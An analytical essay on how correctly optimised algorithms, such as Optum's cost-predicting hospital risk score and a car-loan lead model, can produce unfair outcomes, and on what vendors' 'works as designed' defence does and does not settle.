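# "The algorithm does what it is designed to do": how a correctly optimised objective can produce unfair outcomes, and what the defence is worth

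## The defence, and the difference between a specification and a purpose

In October 2019, researchers reported racial bias in a product of the American health company UnitedHealth Group. The company replied, in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

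Hospitals, courts, schools, insurers and employers use software to score, rank or price people. When somebody shows that the results are worse for one group than for another, the vendor (the organisation that builds and sells the system) or the operator (the one that uses it on people) often replies that the system is not at fault because it achieves its stated objective. This is the works-as-designed defence. The claim that the system achieves its objective is frequently true. UnitedHealth's model did predict cost, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should have built a model to predict cost. Arguing about that requires a way of saying where, in the making of a system, a mistake can occur.

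### From a wish to a program

Requirements engineering, which works out what a software system has to do before anyone writes it, has a good account of the difference between a specification and a purpose. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine (a computer with its program) from the environment, the part of the world that the machine will act on. The customer always wants something to be true of the environment.

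His main example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor when somebody presses the button. The machine can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. As long as these facts about the lift hold, a program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car within a quarter of an inch of the floor.

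Jackson calls the wanted condition the requirement, R, and the facts about the environment E. The specification, S, states what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. In another paper, *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, he describes it as machine behaviour "sufficient to achieve the requirement". He writes the relation between the three as

E, S ⊢ R

which means that R must follow from E and S by logic, with no further knowledge of the world. The programmer needs only S, and can build and test the machine without knowing anything about lifts. That is very convenient, and it is also how a system can pass all its tests and fail. The software may satisfy its specification, Jackson writes, and the results may still be disastrous, because someone misidentified the requirement, expressed it badly or reasoned wrongly about the environment. The machine may never register the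 failure, either. A passenger who gives up waiting and walks off is an event in the lobby, and no sensor reports it.

The purpose behind the requirement is what the system is supposed to bring about in the world, and for whom. Jackson's *Engineering and Software Engineering* places it in the "problem world", the physical and human surroundings that the system touches directly or indirectly. The program is at the other end of the chain. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) apply Jackson's scheme to algorithmic fairness and sort failures by whether they come from the requirements, the specification or the program.

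An invented case shows the whole chain. Suppose a rural school district buys software to plan its bus routes.

| Step | In the bus example | A failure that can enter there |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Children arrive fit to learn, at a cost the district can bear | The district cares about the cost alone, and nobody asks the families |
| Requirements | Every child who lives more than two miles away is at school by 8:25 | Nobody writes down a limit on the length of the ride |
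| Specification | From a list of addresses and average road speeds, produce a timetable with a stop near every address, arrival by 8:25 and the least possible fuel | The average speeds do not hold in January, so a timetable that is correct on paper makes buses late |
| Program | The code that computes the timetable | A bug sends a bus the wrong way down a one-way street |

Suppose the software that plans a school bus route has no bugs and the roads are clear. The route that uses the least fuel happens to start at the most distant hamlet, so the children there board at 5:50 and ride for more than two and a half hours. Fuel use falls by a fifth. When parents complain, the vendor answers that the timetable minimises fuel, as designed. The vendor is right, and the mistake is in the requirements, which never mentioned the length of the ride. A human planner would probably have balked at 5:50 without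 any rule about it, but an optimiser doesn't account for anything the specification omits.

### The words for what a system optimises

The fuel in this example is the objective, the quantity that engineers build a system to maximise, minimise or predict. Trouble with objectives is older than machine learning. Stafford Beer was a British management consultant and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how complex systems regulate themselves. In *The Culpabliss Error*, Beer (1996) tells a story from the 1950s about Selfridges, the London department store. The store's managers divided each department's profit by its floor area, planning to copy the department with the highest figure. That turned out to be the rest rooms, which had coin-operated cubicles. The arithmetic was correct, but the store did not copy the rest rooms, because a person looked at the result before acting on it. Software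 that acts on its own scores has no such review unless somebody builds one in.

Unlike the bus software, which makes plans, many of the disputed systems make predictions. Suppose the district adds a model that predicts which children will turn up each morning, so that drivers can skip empty stops. Engineers train such a model on past records, and the recorded outcome it learns to predict is called the target variable, or label. Here the label is whether the driver scanned the child's pass. The scan is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, which is whether the child needs the bus. In the hamlet, some children who need the bus don't ride it, because their families have given up on the 5:50 start and drive them in. The records therefore show few riders, the model predicts few riders, and the bus no longer comes.

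"Proxy" has another meaning in this field, and the two are easy to confuse. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* gives examples of both. A ZIP code can be a proxy for race because American neighbourhoods remain segregated, and in that case an input reveals a protected characteristic. Arrest data are a poor proxy for crime because they measure police activity better than they measure criminal conduct. That fault is in the target, and removing ZIP codes from the inputs would not fix it.

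A model is calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. The bus model is calibrated if, among children given a 20 per cent chance of riding, one in five rides in both the hamlet and the town. That same model is the reason the hamlet has lost its stop. Calibration compares scores with the recorded outcome, so it cannot show whether that was the right outcome to record.

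Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification serves its purpose. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of university course slides, lists a "validation formula" named after Jackson and his collaborator Pamela Zave. Verifying the bus timetable means confirming that no cheaper timetable satisfies the same conditions. Validating it could start with an adult taking the 5:50 bus to see whether the timetable serves its purpose. A company that says its algorithm works as designed is reporting only that verification succeeded.

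### Four forms of the defence

The simplest form of the defence is that the system predicts its target accurately. UnitedHealth's sentence is an example. A company that argues this way concedes, perhaps without noticing, that its defence depends on the choice of target, since an accurate prediction of the wrong quantity helps no one. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a recommender system perfectly predicts which content will maximise engagement, then maximises it, and so succeeds at its task but still does harm. The paper also rejects the usual remedy of collecting more data, because more records of impulsive behaviour do not close the gap between engagement and welfare.

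Other companies say that the system satisfies a recognised fairness measure, such as calibration. This is a better answer, because these companies accept that accuracy was not enough and that fairness belongs in the specification. But as Rehak (2025) points out in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, there are many such measures, and some contradict others. Somebody therefore had to choose this one and should explain why. A fair specification can also fail to produce a fair result. Kulynych and colleagues imagine policing software that sends out patrols with the same rate of false alarms in every district. It is fair by that measure, but minorities could still see far more patrols than anyone else. Their other example is a face-recognition system that works equally well on every skin colour but takes away the whole population's privacy.

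They put the general point into symbols. Let θ stand for the settings of a system, B(θ) for the benefit that it really brings to people, and B̂(θ) for that benefit as the provider has written it down. Imagine a provider of perfect goodwill, who considers every setting at which neither its own return nor the benefit to people can rise without the other falling, and who then picks the one that is best for people. Working from B̂, the provider picks θ\*. Working from B, it would have picked θ°. The difference

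ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°)

is the harm that comes purely from misdescribing what people need. For one class of benefit functions (strictly concave ones) and small errors, the size of this loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error makes the loss about four times as large. Goodwill does not enter into it.

Outside certification serves a similar purpose to a fairness measure. Workday, which makes hiring software, had announced two third-party accreditations when Fortune (2025) reported on a discrimination suit that the company calls "without merit". How much the accreditations should reassure an applicant depends on what the accreditors checked.

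Another defence is that the system was never meant to do what its critics ask of it. Sometimes this is correct. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) describes how school boards in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet went without. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Nobody devised alphabetical order as a way to ration teachers, and it would be odd to blame whoever did devise it. But a vendor who uses this defence concedes that the system is unfit for the use under attack, and the harm remains even if the defence is true. The vendor of the bus timetable could truthfully say that its software is not a child-welfare tool, but children would still be on the bus at 5:50. The defence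 also leaves open whether the vendor knew about the use under attack, or sold the product for it, and whether the narrower aim was reasonable.

Finally, a vendor can say that the customer chose the goal, or that a person makes the decision. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that sells the cost model, said the model was one of many elements in selecting patients, including, "most importantly, the doctor's expertise", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Operators use the same argument. When employees sued Meta, alleging that AI had selected them for redundancy, the company replied that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" (Faragher, 2026, *Meta employees file lawsuit alleging AI redundancy selection*). This defence concedes a lot, because it accepts that some identifiable person or organisation answers for the goal. But that person may not have had a real choice.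 A customer can only choose among the goals that the vendor offers, and may never change the default. A doctor who reads a risk score may not know that it forecasts spending, and one who almost never departs from the score is deciding very little.

### What the defence does settle

A works-as-designed defence, when true, shows that nobody needs to look for a bug and that a more accurate model of the same target would change little. In Jackson's terms, the program satisfies the specification, so any fault lies in the specification, the assumptions about the world, the requirements or the purpose. There may also be no fault. The goal may be good despite its drawbacks, and critics may be asking the system to repair a problem it did not cause.

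The dispute is then about the goal, and engineers have no special authority over that. Rehak argues that nobody can optimise anything until someone has said what counts as better. When people disagree about that, settling the question is politics, and a system cannot settle it because it needs the answer before it can optimise. He contrasts this with software that uses a machine's vibrations to predict which part will fail. The goal and the means are both uncontroversial there, so "it works as designed" is very nearly a complete answer. That defence weakens as disagreement about the goal grows.

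### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

All of this assumes that a system's purpose is distinct from its behaviour, which Beer denied. "The purpose of a system is what it does" was his maxim from the 1970s onwards, and he repeated it in an address published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). He saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his own car developed new faults while it waited. He guessed that the company did this to keep little money tied up in stock, but he called it a system for not supplying spare parts. The technologist Anil Dash (2024), in *Systems*, draws the lesson that "the machine is never broken" and that one should start by assuming the results, welcome or not, are exactly what the system was designed to produce. On this reading,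 anyone who defends an algorithm by saying that it works as designed is admitting that it was designed to produce its unfair outcomes.

In April 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander renewed the obvious objection to the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure them all, but cancer is hard to cure. The New York bus system emits four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but its purpose is to move New Yorkers around. Alexander argued that the maxim treats such failures and side effects as purposes, which leaves people suspecting malice wherever they see a bad result. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, he accepted the weaker claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider that it may be succeeding at some other, hidden purpose. He insisted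 that one should then investigate whether it is.

Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander*, replied that the maxim fits some systems and not others. It misleads when the bad result comes from the difficulty of the problem, as with cancer, but a system's behaviour is a fair guide to its purpose when its incentives and structure cause the result and a different structure would change it.

Alexander seems right that "purpose" is more useful if it keeps its ordinary meaning, since a biased score need not come from anybody who wanted bias. But Reddy's test is the one to apply to software, because it is often easy to run on an optimised system. The bus district can cap every ride at an hour, compute the timetable again and see how much more fuel it needs. If the cap adds 2 per cent and the district still refuses it, "side effect" no longer describes the long rides very well. Calling a harm a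 side effect doesn't excuse it anyway. One can accept everything Alexander says about New York's buses and still expect the city to do something about the exhaust. Beer coined the word "culpabliss", meaning culpable ignorance of consequence, for decisions with "unacknowledged but perfectly predictable consequences".

### Can an algorithm be biased?

A related dispute is over what to blame for biased results. In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, commented that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Many researchers share that view, and some go further, saying that calling an algorithm biased at all is a category mistake because an algorithm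 is only mathematics.

Stinson answers that the two sides mean different things by "algorithm". Clearly, a bare piece of mathematics has no bias, while a whole computer system in use at a police force or personnel department can have one. She uses a sense in between, a set of rules for a particular task, and argues that such rules can be biased for one task and harmless for another. Alphabetical order does no harm at a conference registration desk, where everybody gets the same badge. In Toronto, it caused one group of children to miss two weeks of school, and there was no dataset to clean up.

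She also separates where a bias arises from who is responsible for it. Programmers with the best intentions can build a biased model, and finding bias in a dataset does not show that the people who gathered the data acted badly. *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* (2026), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, focuses more on responsibility, and traces it to the people who decide what a system may generate, which safeguards it has and how the company responds to complaints. Stinson lists the stages where bias can enter: problem selection, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use. The choice of what to predict is part of problem selection, which comes before data collection.

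## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

UnitedHealth's cost model is the standard example of a system that went wrong at that early stage. The model is part of Impact Pro, a data-analysis program that Optum sells to hospitals and insurers. Hospitals used the model's scores to help decide which patients should get extra care.

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes. A patient with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease might get a dedicated nurse, home visits and faster appointments to help prevent emergencies. Preventing them can also save the hospital money, because some insurers' contracts now make hospitals bear part of the financial risk of their patients' care. However, nurses are expensive and the programmes have few places.

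Ideally, places in the programme would go to the patients it would help most. No record shows who they are, because nobody can observe the same patient both with a nurse and without one. Health systems therefore assume that the patients who need the most care will benefit most, and try to find them. Datasets don't record future need either, so the developers predicted spending, which insurance data do record. The score therefore used cost as a proxy for need, and need as a proxy for benefit.

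The model uses one year of a patient's insurance claims (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and itemised costs) to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It does not use race as an input. At the hospital that researchers later studied, anyone who scored above the 97th percentile went straight onto the list for the programme. A patient's own doctor received a summary of the records and a prompt to consider enrolment only if the patient scored above the 55th percentile.

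### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software of this kind. Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician at the University of California, Berkeley, was able to because he was at a health system that had bought the model, according to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* He and his co-authors could see the inputs, the target, the scores and what later happened to the patients.

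*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and had either commercial insurance or Medicare, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the results. The researchers tested whether the score was calibrated across race, first for the next year's costs and then for the next year's health.

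Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who audited the model on its cost predictions would have passed it.

The second check gave a very different result. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This count depends partly on who gets diagnosed, so the laboratory results are useful corroboration. At equal scores, Black patients had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using clinical trials and long-term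 studies of other patients, the researchers estimated that gaps of that size imply differences in mortality of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for blood sugar.

The researchers simulated how this affected places in the programme. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

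That last figure became the headline number, but it measures how large the gap was at the cut-off, not what a better model would achieve. The simulation used hindsight, swapping patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have, and it never brought in a sick White patient from below the cut-off. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, its top group was 26.7 per cent Black.

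### Why an accurate forecast of cost had to understate illness

Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, 58 per cent more than the 1.20 among White patients. Yet their care cost only 12 per cent more, $8,442 a year against $7,540. A score that predicts spending therefore reflects the small difference in cost and misses most of the difference in illness. On average, the model put Black patients at the 52nd percentile and White patients at the 50th.

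The difference is clearer among patients who were equally ill. Among those with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. The gap narrowed to $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending for a White patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. The model correctly predicts spending of $12,000 each for two patients, one White and one Black. They get the same score and the same place in the queue, even though the White patient has four conditions and the Black patient has five.

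In symbols, let R be the score, C the cost that follows and H the patient's illness. The model is calibrated for cost, so

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

where E[C | R, Black] is the average cost of Black patients with score R. If spending rises steadily with illness, but is lower for Black patients at every level of illness, then two groups can only cost the same if the Black group is sicker:

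E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Even a perfect forecast of next year's bills would rank patients in the same unfair order. As Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

Adding race to the inputs would not have helped much. At equal scores, Black patients cost about 3 or 4 per cent more than White patients, so a cost model that included race would probably have raised Black patients' scores by only about that much, because there was no larger difference in cost to correct.

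The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients partly because the two groups received different kinds of care. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). At the same level of illness, they had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher dialysis costs. Poverty explains some of this, since even an insured patient may lack a car, child care or time off work. Distrust of doctors also has a long history among Black Americans, and doctors' prejudices affect what care they offer. An Oakland experiment cited in the study randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up noticeably more of the preventive care on offer.

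The study doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes, and the breakdown doesn't affect the score. A patient who couldn't get to the clinic and one the clinic turned away both appear in the claims data as low-cost patients. Obermeyer later pointed out that the same is true of poor, rural and less-educated patients of any race.

Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who works on machine learning in health care, said the finding did not surprise him. *Study Highlights Racial Bias in Optum Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Medicare Agent News, 2019) quotes him as saying that most of what a model learns is right and roughly 5 per cent is "silly, wrong things". That may describe many medical models, but it doesn't describe this case very well, because the model had correctly learned that these patients would cost less. In Jackson's terms, the mistake was in E, the facts assumed about the world.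 The people who used the score to find the neediest patients wrongly assumed that cost tracked need equally well for everybody.

### Was cost a reasonable thing to predict?

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" treats cost as a reasonable target, up to a point. Saving money was one of the programme's goals, and the patients with the highest future costs might plausibly have the most to gain. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the leading risk-scoring tools, including Optum's Impact Pro and products from 3M, Verisk, Milliman and the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, and graded them all on how well they predicted cost. Hospitals and university researchers had built similar models of their own. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

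Still, the argument from savings is weaker than it looks, because total cost includes much that no nurse can prevent. A patient with a transplant booked for March will be very expensive whether or not anyone makes home visits. When care management saves money, it does so by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget should therefore look for avoidable costs.

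Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and evaluating them on the remaining third. All three models used the same training method and excluded race, so only the target differed. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The researchers then looked at the 3 per cent of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

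| What the model learned to predict | Share of all spending in its top 3% | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but it predicted total cost less well, capturing 12.1 per cent of spending instead of 16.5. It was practically as good as the cost model at predicting avoidable spending, which is the part the programme can influence. The model trained on avoidable cost found more avoidable costs than the total-cost model did, and it picked one and a half times as many Black patients. Total cost was a defensible first guess at a target, but even a hospital with purely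 financial motives would have had good reason to change it.

The researchers call the underlying fault label choice bias, which they define as the difference between the best possible prediction of what one wants to know and the prediction of a model trained on the recorded outcome. The bias is hard to notice because all three targets look fine by the usual measures. Their predictions are highly correlated, and an analyst could justify choosing any of the three. They differ far more in who gets the places than in how well they predict.

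Illness may not be the ideal target either. The study and the health systems both assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme's nurses, but nobody tested that assumption here. Some patients may be too sick for a care manager to help.

### How much did the doctors correct?

In 2019, Optum defended more than the accuracy of its cost forecast. In a statement quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, it called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying that the score was only one of the elements meant for selecting patients and that the doctor's judgement counted for more. UnitedHealth added in the Star Tribune that Impact Pro also uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in care that doctors can then act on.

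This is fair in principle, since a doctor may know that a patient has been skipping appointments because of a bus timetable, which the claims data don't show. The hospital's records show who got into the programme, so Obermeyer and colleagues could check how doctors used their discretion in practice.

Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, 26.9 per cent would have been Black. The doctors could therefore have corrected the score much more than they did without going outside the group it had selected. Enrolment also did a poor job of reaching the sickest patients in general. The enrolled patients had 3.3 per cent of all the active chronic conditions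 in the sample, while an equally large group chosen by predicted illness alone would have had 7.6 per cent.

Doctors don't deserve all the blame for this. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient belonged to and whether they lived in a nursing home, and the simulations could not account for everything that happens between a prompt and enrolment. Doctors were also working from a list based on the score, so they were never prompted about a sick patient at the 50th percentile. Whatever the reasons, "the doctor decides" described the formal procedure much better than it described the results.

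### "Incorrect use"

By 2020 Optum was disputing the study more firmly. A spokesman, Tyler Mason, told a reporter that it had "grossly mischaracterized" the model based on one health system's "incorrect use", which he called "completely inconsistent with any recommended use of the tool". The company said that the model was recommended for estimating future costs, not for helping doctors make decisions about care, and that it did not produce racial bias when used properly.

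Obermeyer accepted that the model predicted cost. Medicare Agent News had already reported his co-author Brian Powers saying that it "did a great job" of predicting costs, the task its makers had set it. Both sides therefore agreed that the model worked as designed. In his reply in Massive Science, Obermeyer disputed the idea that a single hospital had misunderstood the tool. He wrote that everyone knew it predicted cost, and that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". He included researchers like himself.

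The company's own words make the later defence hard to accept. In 2019 it had said that the cost model was one of several elements intended for selecting patients, the use it later called incorrect. Optum's product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, offers to "identify individuals who will benefit most from population health management programs." A hospital that bought the product on that description and then used it to choose patients for such a programme was not misusing it in any ordinary sense. Optum could answer that the page describes the whole product, with its hundreds of clinical measures, and that this hospital relied on one component. That would be a better argument, but a much narrower one than saying that the hospital's use was contrary to "any recommended use".

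### Regulators, and a new target

On 25 October 2019, the day *Science* published the study, the heads of New York State's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. Because the algorithm relied on past spending, they wrote, it "appears to inherently prioritize white patients who have had greater access to healthcare". The letter called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker then sent letters to two federal agencies and five of the largest health companies, Wyden's office announced.

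The researchers contacted Optum after finishing their analysis, and its engineers were more receptive than its press office. Optum repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the finding. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. This rules out one hospital's unusual patients as the cause of the original result.

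The two teams then worked together on a fix, with the researchers unpaid. They kept the inputs, the training process and the exclusion of race, but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. They used no special fairness technique. This result makes it hard to see the bias as an unavoidable side effect of prediction. It easily passes Reddy's test, because a different structure changed the outcome at little expense.

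When Obermeyer testified to the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024, he did not know whether Optum had sold the repaired version. According to the hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), he said the company's response had been very positive "on one level", but it was "not totally clear" what had happened since, or whether the original was still on the market for its original purpose. He believed that models of this kind were still in use, and said that none of the companies had publicly disowned them. Wyden, who chaired the hearing, guessed that perhaps 100 million patients were still affected, but Obermeyer did not confirm the number.

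The engine behind Impact Pro now includes models that predict hospital admissions and avoidable emergency visits as well as cost, according to a white paper from Optum. These targets are close to the study's avoidable-cost model, although customers can presumably still rank patients by total cost. The consulting firm Milliman, which sells a competing product, tested its own scores for racial bias in 2020 and acknowledged that most risk-scoring algorithms predict cost, not illness. It also noted that people who can't get to a doctor may never be diagnosed, so their illnesses are missing from the claims and can't raise their scores. A count of recorded conditions is a much better proxy for illness than cost, but it still underestimates illness among people who have trouble getting care.

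Researchers have used the case to look for earlier warnings. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that compares possible prediction targets on a small sample. With 1,024 patient records, half from Black patients and half from White patients, it could identify the fairest of the three targets in the original experiment before anyone trained a full model. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional test of validity would have cleared the cost model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That is true of the industry's tests, which compared predictions with cost, but it underestimates ordinary statistics. A comparison of scores with diagnoses and blood tests, made separately for each race, exposed the problem in 2019. Any hospital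 that holds its own patients' records could make the same comparison.

Obermeyer told the Senate that developers should have to state exactly what their models predict. A company whose model forecasts cost should not be allowed to advertise it as forecasting "risk" or "need". He compared this to drug regulation, where a manufacturer must name the outcome a drug is supposed to improve. He also wanted independent parties to test each model on data the developer had never seen. (He co-founded a company that offers such tests free to developers.) A rule of this kind would still allow cost models, but it would make it much harder for a hospital to buy one by mistake, or for a vendor to say afterwards that the hospital should have known.

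Regulators have so far taken a different approach. In July 2024, New York's financial regulator issued guidance on AI that holds insurers responsible for biased tools, including those they buy from others, and requires them to look for a less biased alternative if a tool disadvantages one group. But as Newsday describes it, the guidance concerns underwriting and pricing, so it would not cover choosing patients for a nurse.

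The federal rule comes closer. In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In June 2026, after a federal court had struck down the parts on gender identity, HHS (2026) announced that the core protections remained in effect. One section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through such tools. It also requires them to keep looking for tools with "input variables or factors that measure race", colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from the ones they find.

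The duty to look for discrimination therefore depends on a model's inputs, but the problem with Impact Pro was that its target was cost. The model never used race, and the duty would cover it only because it used age and sex. If a vendor removed those two inputs and still predicted cost, the hospital's sickest Black patients would very probably still be too low on the list. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the hospital, but it would have no specific duty to look for the problem.

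## How a car-loan company decided what to predict

Obermeyer and his colleagues could see which target Optum had chosen, but they did not observe its developers choosing it, and outsiders rarely can. *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, by Passi and Barocas (2019), gives the most detailed account of such a choice. It examines problem formulation, the work of turning a loose goal into something a model can predict. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company from June to November 2017 and took more than 400 pages of notes. They use pseudonyms for the staff, the company (DataVector) and its car-loan subsidiary (CarCorp).

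CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a low credit score (between 300 and 600) or hardly any credit history. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers, who contact the borrowers.

### From a good lead to a credit score

The project began when Brian, a project manager, wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. This already raised a question of fairness, because quality depends on whose interests count. A borrower might think a good lead is one that ends in a loan she can repay. Nobody at CarCorp seems to have raised this, perhaps because the dealers were the customers.

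The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone on the business side agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers approve loans in different ways, so a lead that is useless to one may suit another. The task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve a loan.

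To do that, CarCorp needed records of what dealers had decided. It processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had financed, since they had little to gain from it. The data scientists said matching was impossible without those records and urged the business team to start collecting them. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

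They settled on credit scores. Ron, a business analyst, pointed out that two people could have the same age, income and housing costs, but a dealer might finance only one of them because their credit scores were so different. American law barred CarCorp from getting anyone's exact score without consent, but other companies had supplied approximate ranges for about 100,000 leads, roughly a tenth of the total. These ranges improved CarCorp's forecasts of who would get a loan, and the business team wondered whether a model could estimate them for the remaining leads.

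The suppliers' ranges didn't line up. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile them, the analysts proposed using only two classes, above 500 and below, because market research and some word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. A good lead was now anyone above 500, and the model no longer had to account for differences between dealers.

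Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The company used whether a person could get finance as a proxy for the quality of the lead, the dealer's decision as a proxy for whether they could get finance, and the credit score as a proxy for the dealer's decision. Each substitution was reasonable given the one before it.

The model didn't work. Many leads were in the 476 to 525 range, which straddles the cut-off, and its predictions there were only slightly better than a coin toss. The team added free tax and housing data for each ZIP code. This raised another fairness question, because ZIP codes can reveal race in the United States, but the only recorded result is that accuracy did not improve. The team also considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but decided against it because Alex couldn't tell beforehand whether it would help. Two months later the company halted the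 project.

Alex blamed the data, while Ron blamed the population. Ron said that people with good credit are much alike, but that there are "a thousand reasons" for bad credit, including divorce and gambling, and most of them never show up in the data. That is a good explanation of why nobody could sort people around a score of 500. But the project was supposed to find better leads for dealers, and by this point Ron was judging it by that cut-off.

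### Which version would have been fair?

Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of what they were building. A debate would probably have mattered most when they moved from matching to classification.

Two invented borrowers illustrate how the models differ. Rosa has a score of 480, and one dealer in her county has often financed people like her. A matching model sends her to that dealer, but a classification model discards her because her score is below 500, so no dealer receives her name. Dan has a score of 530 and lives in a neighbourhood whose residents the local dealers usually turn down. The matching model learns this pattern and predicts that he is unlikely to get a loan. The classification model passes his name on because his score is above 500, and a dealer who would not have sought him out may at least consider him.

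Someone who wants as many people as possible to have a chance of a loan will therefore prefer matching, while someone who mainly wants to stop repeating the dealers' prejudices may prefer classification. Passi and Barocas don't think either concern is clearly more serious, so they don't say which version is fairer.

That seems right, but CarCorp's staff could have done better without settling the philosophical question. A few dealers did share their decisions, so the staff could have counted how many of the people those dealers financed had scores below 500. If there were many, the cut-off was a bad idea on any principle, including a commercial one. The argument for classification also depends on credit scores being less tainted than dealers' decisions, and nobody checked that either.

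If the model had worked, CarCorp could truthfully have told Rosa that it was classifying leads as designed. But the design used the number 500 partly because it saved Alex from reconciling overlapping ranges. The works-as-designed defence suggests that someone deliberately chose the objective, and there was hardly a point at which anyone at CarCorp did so.

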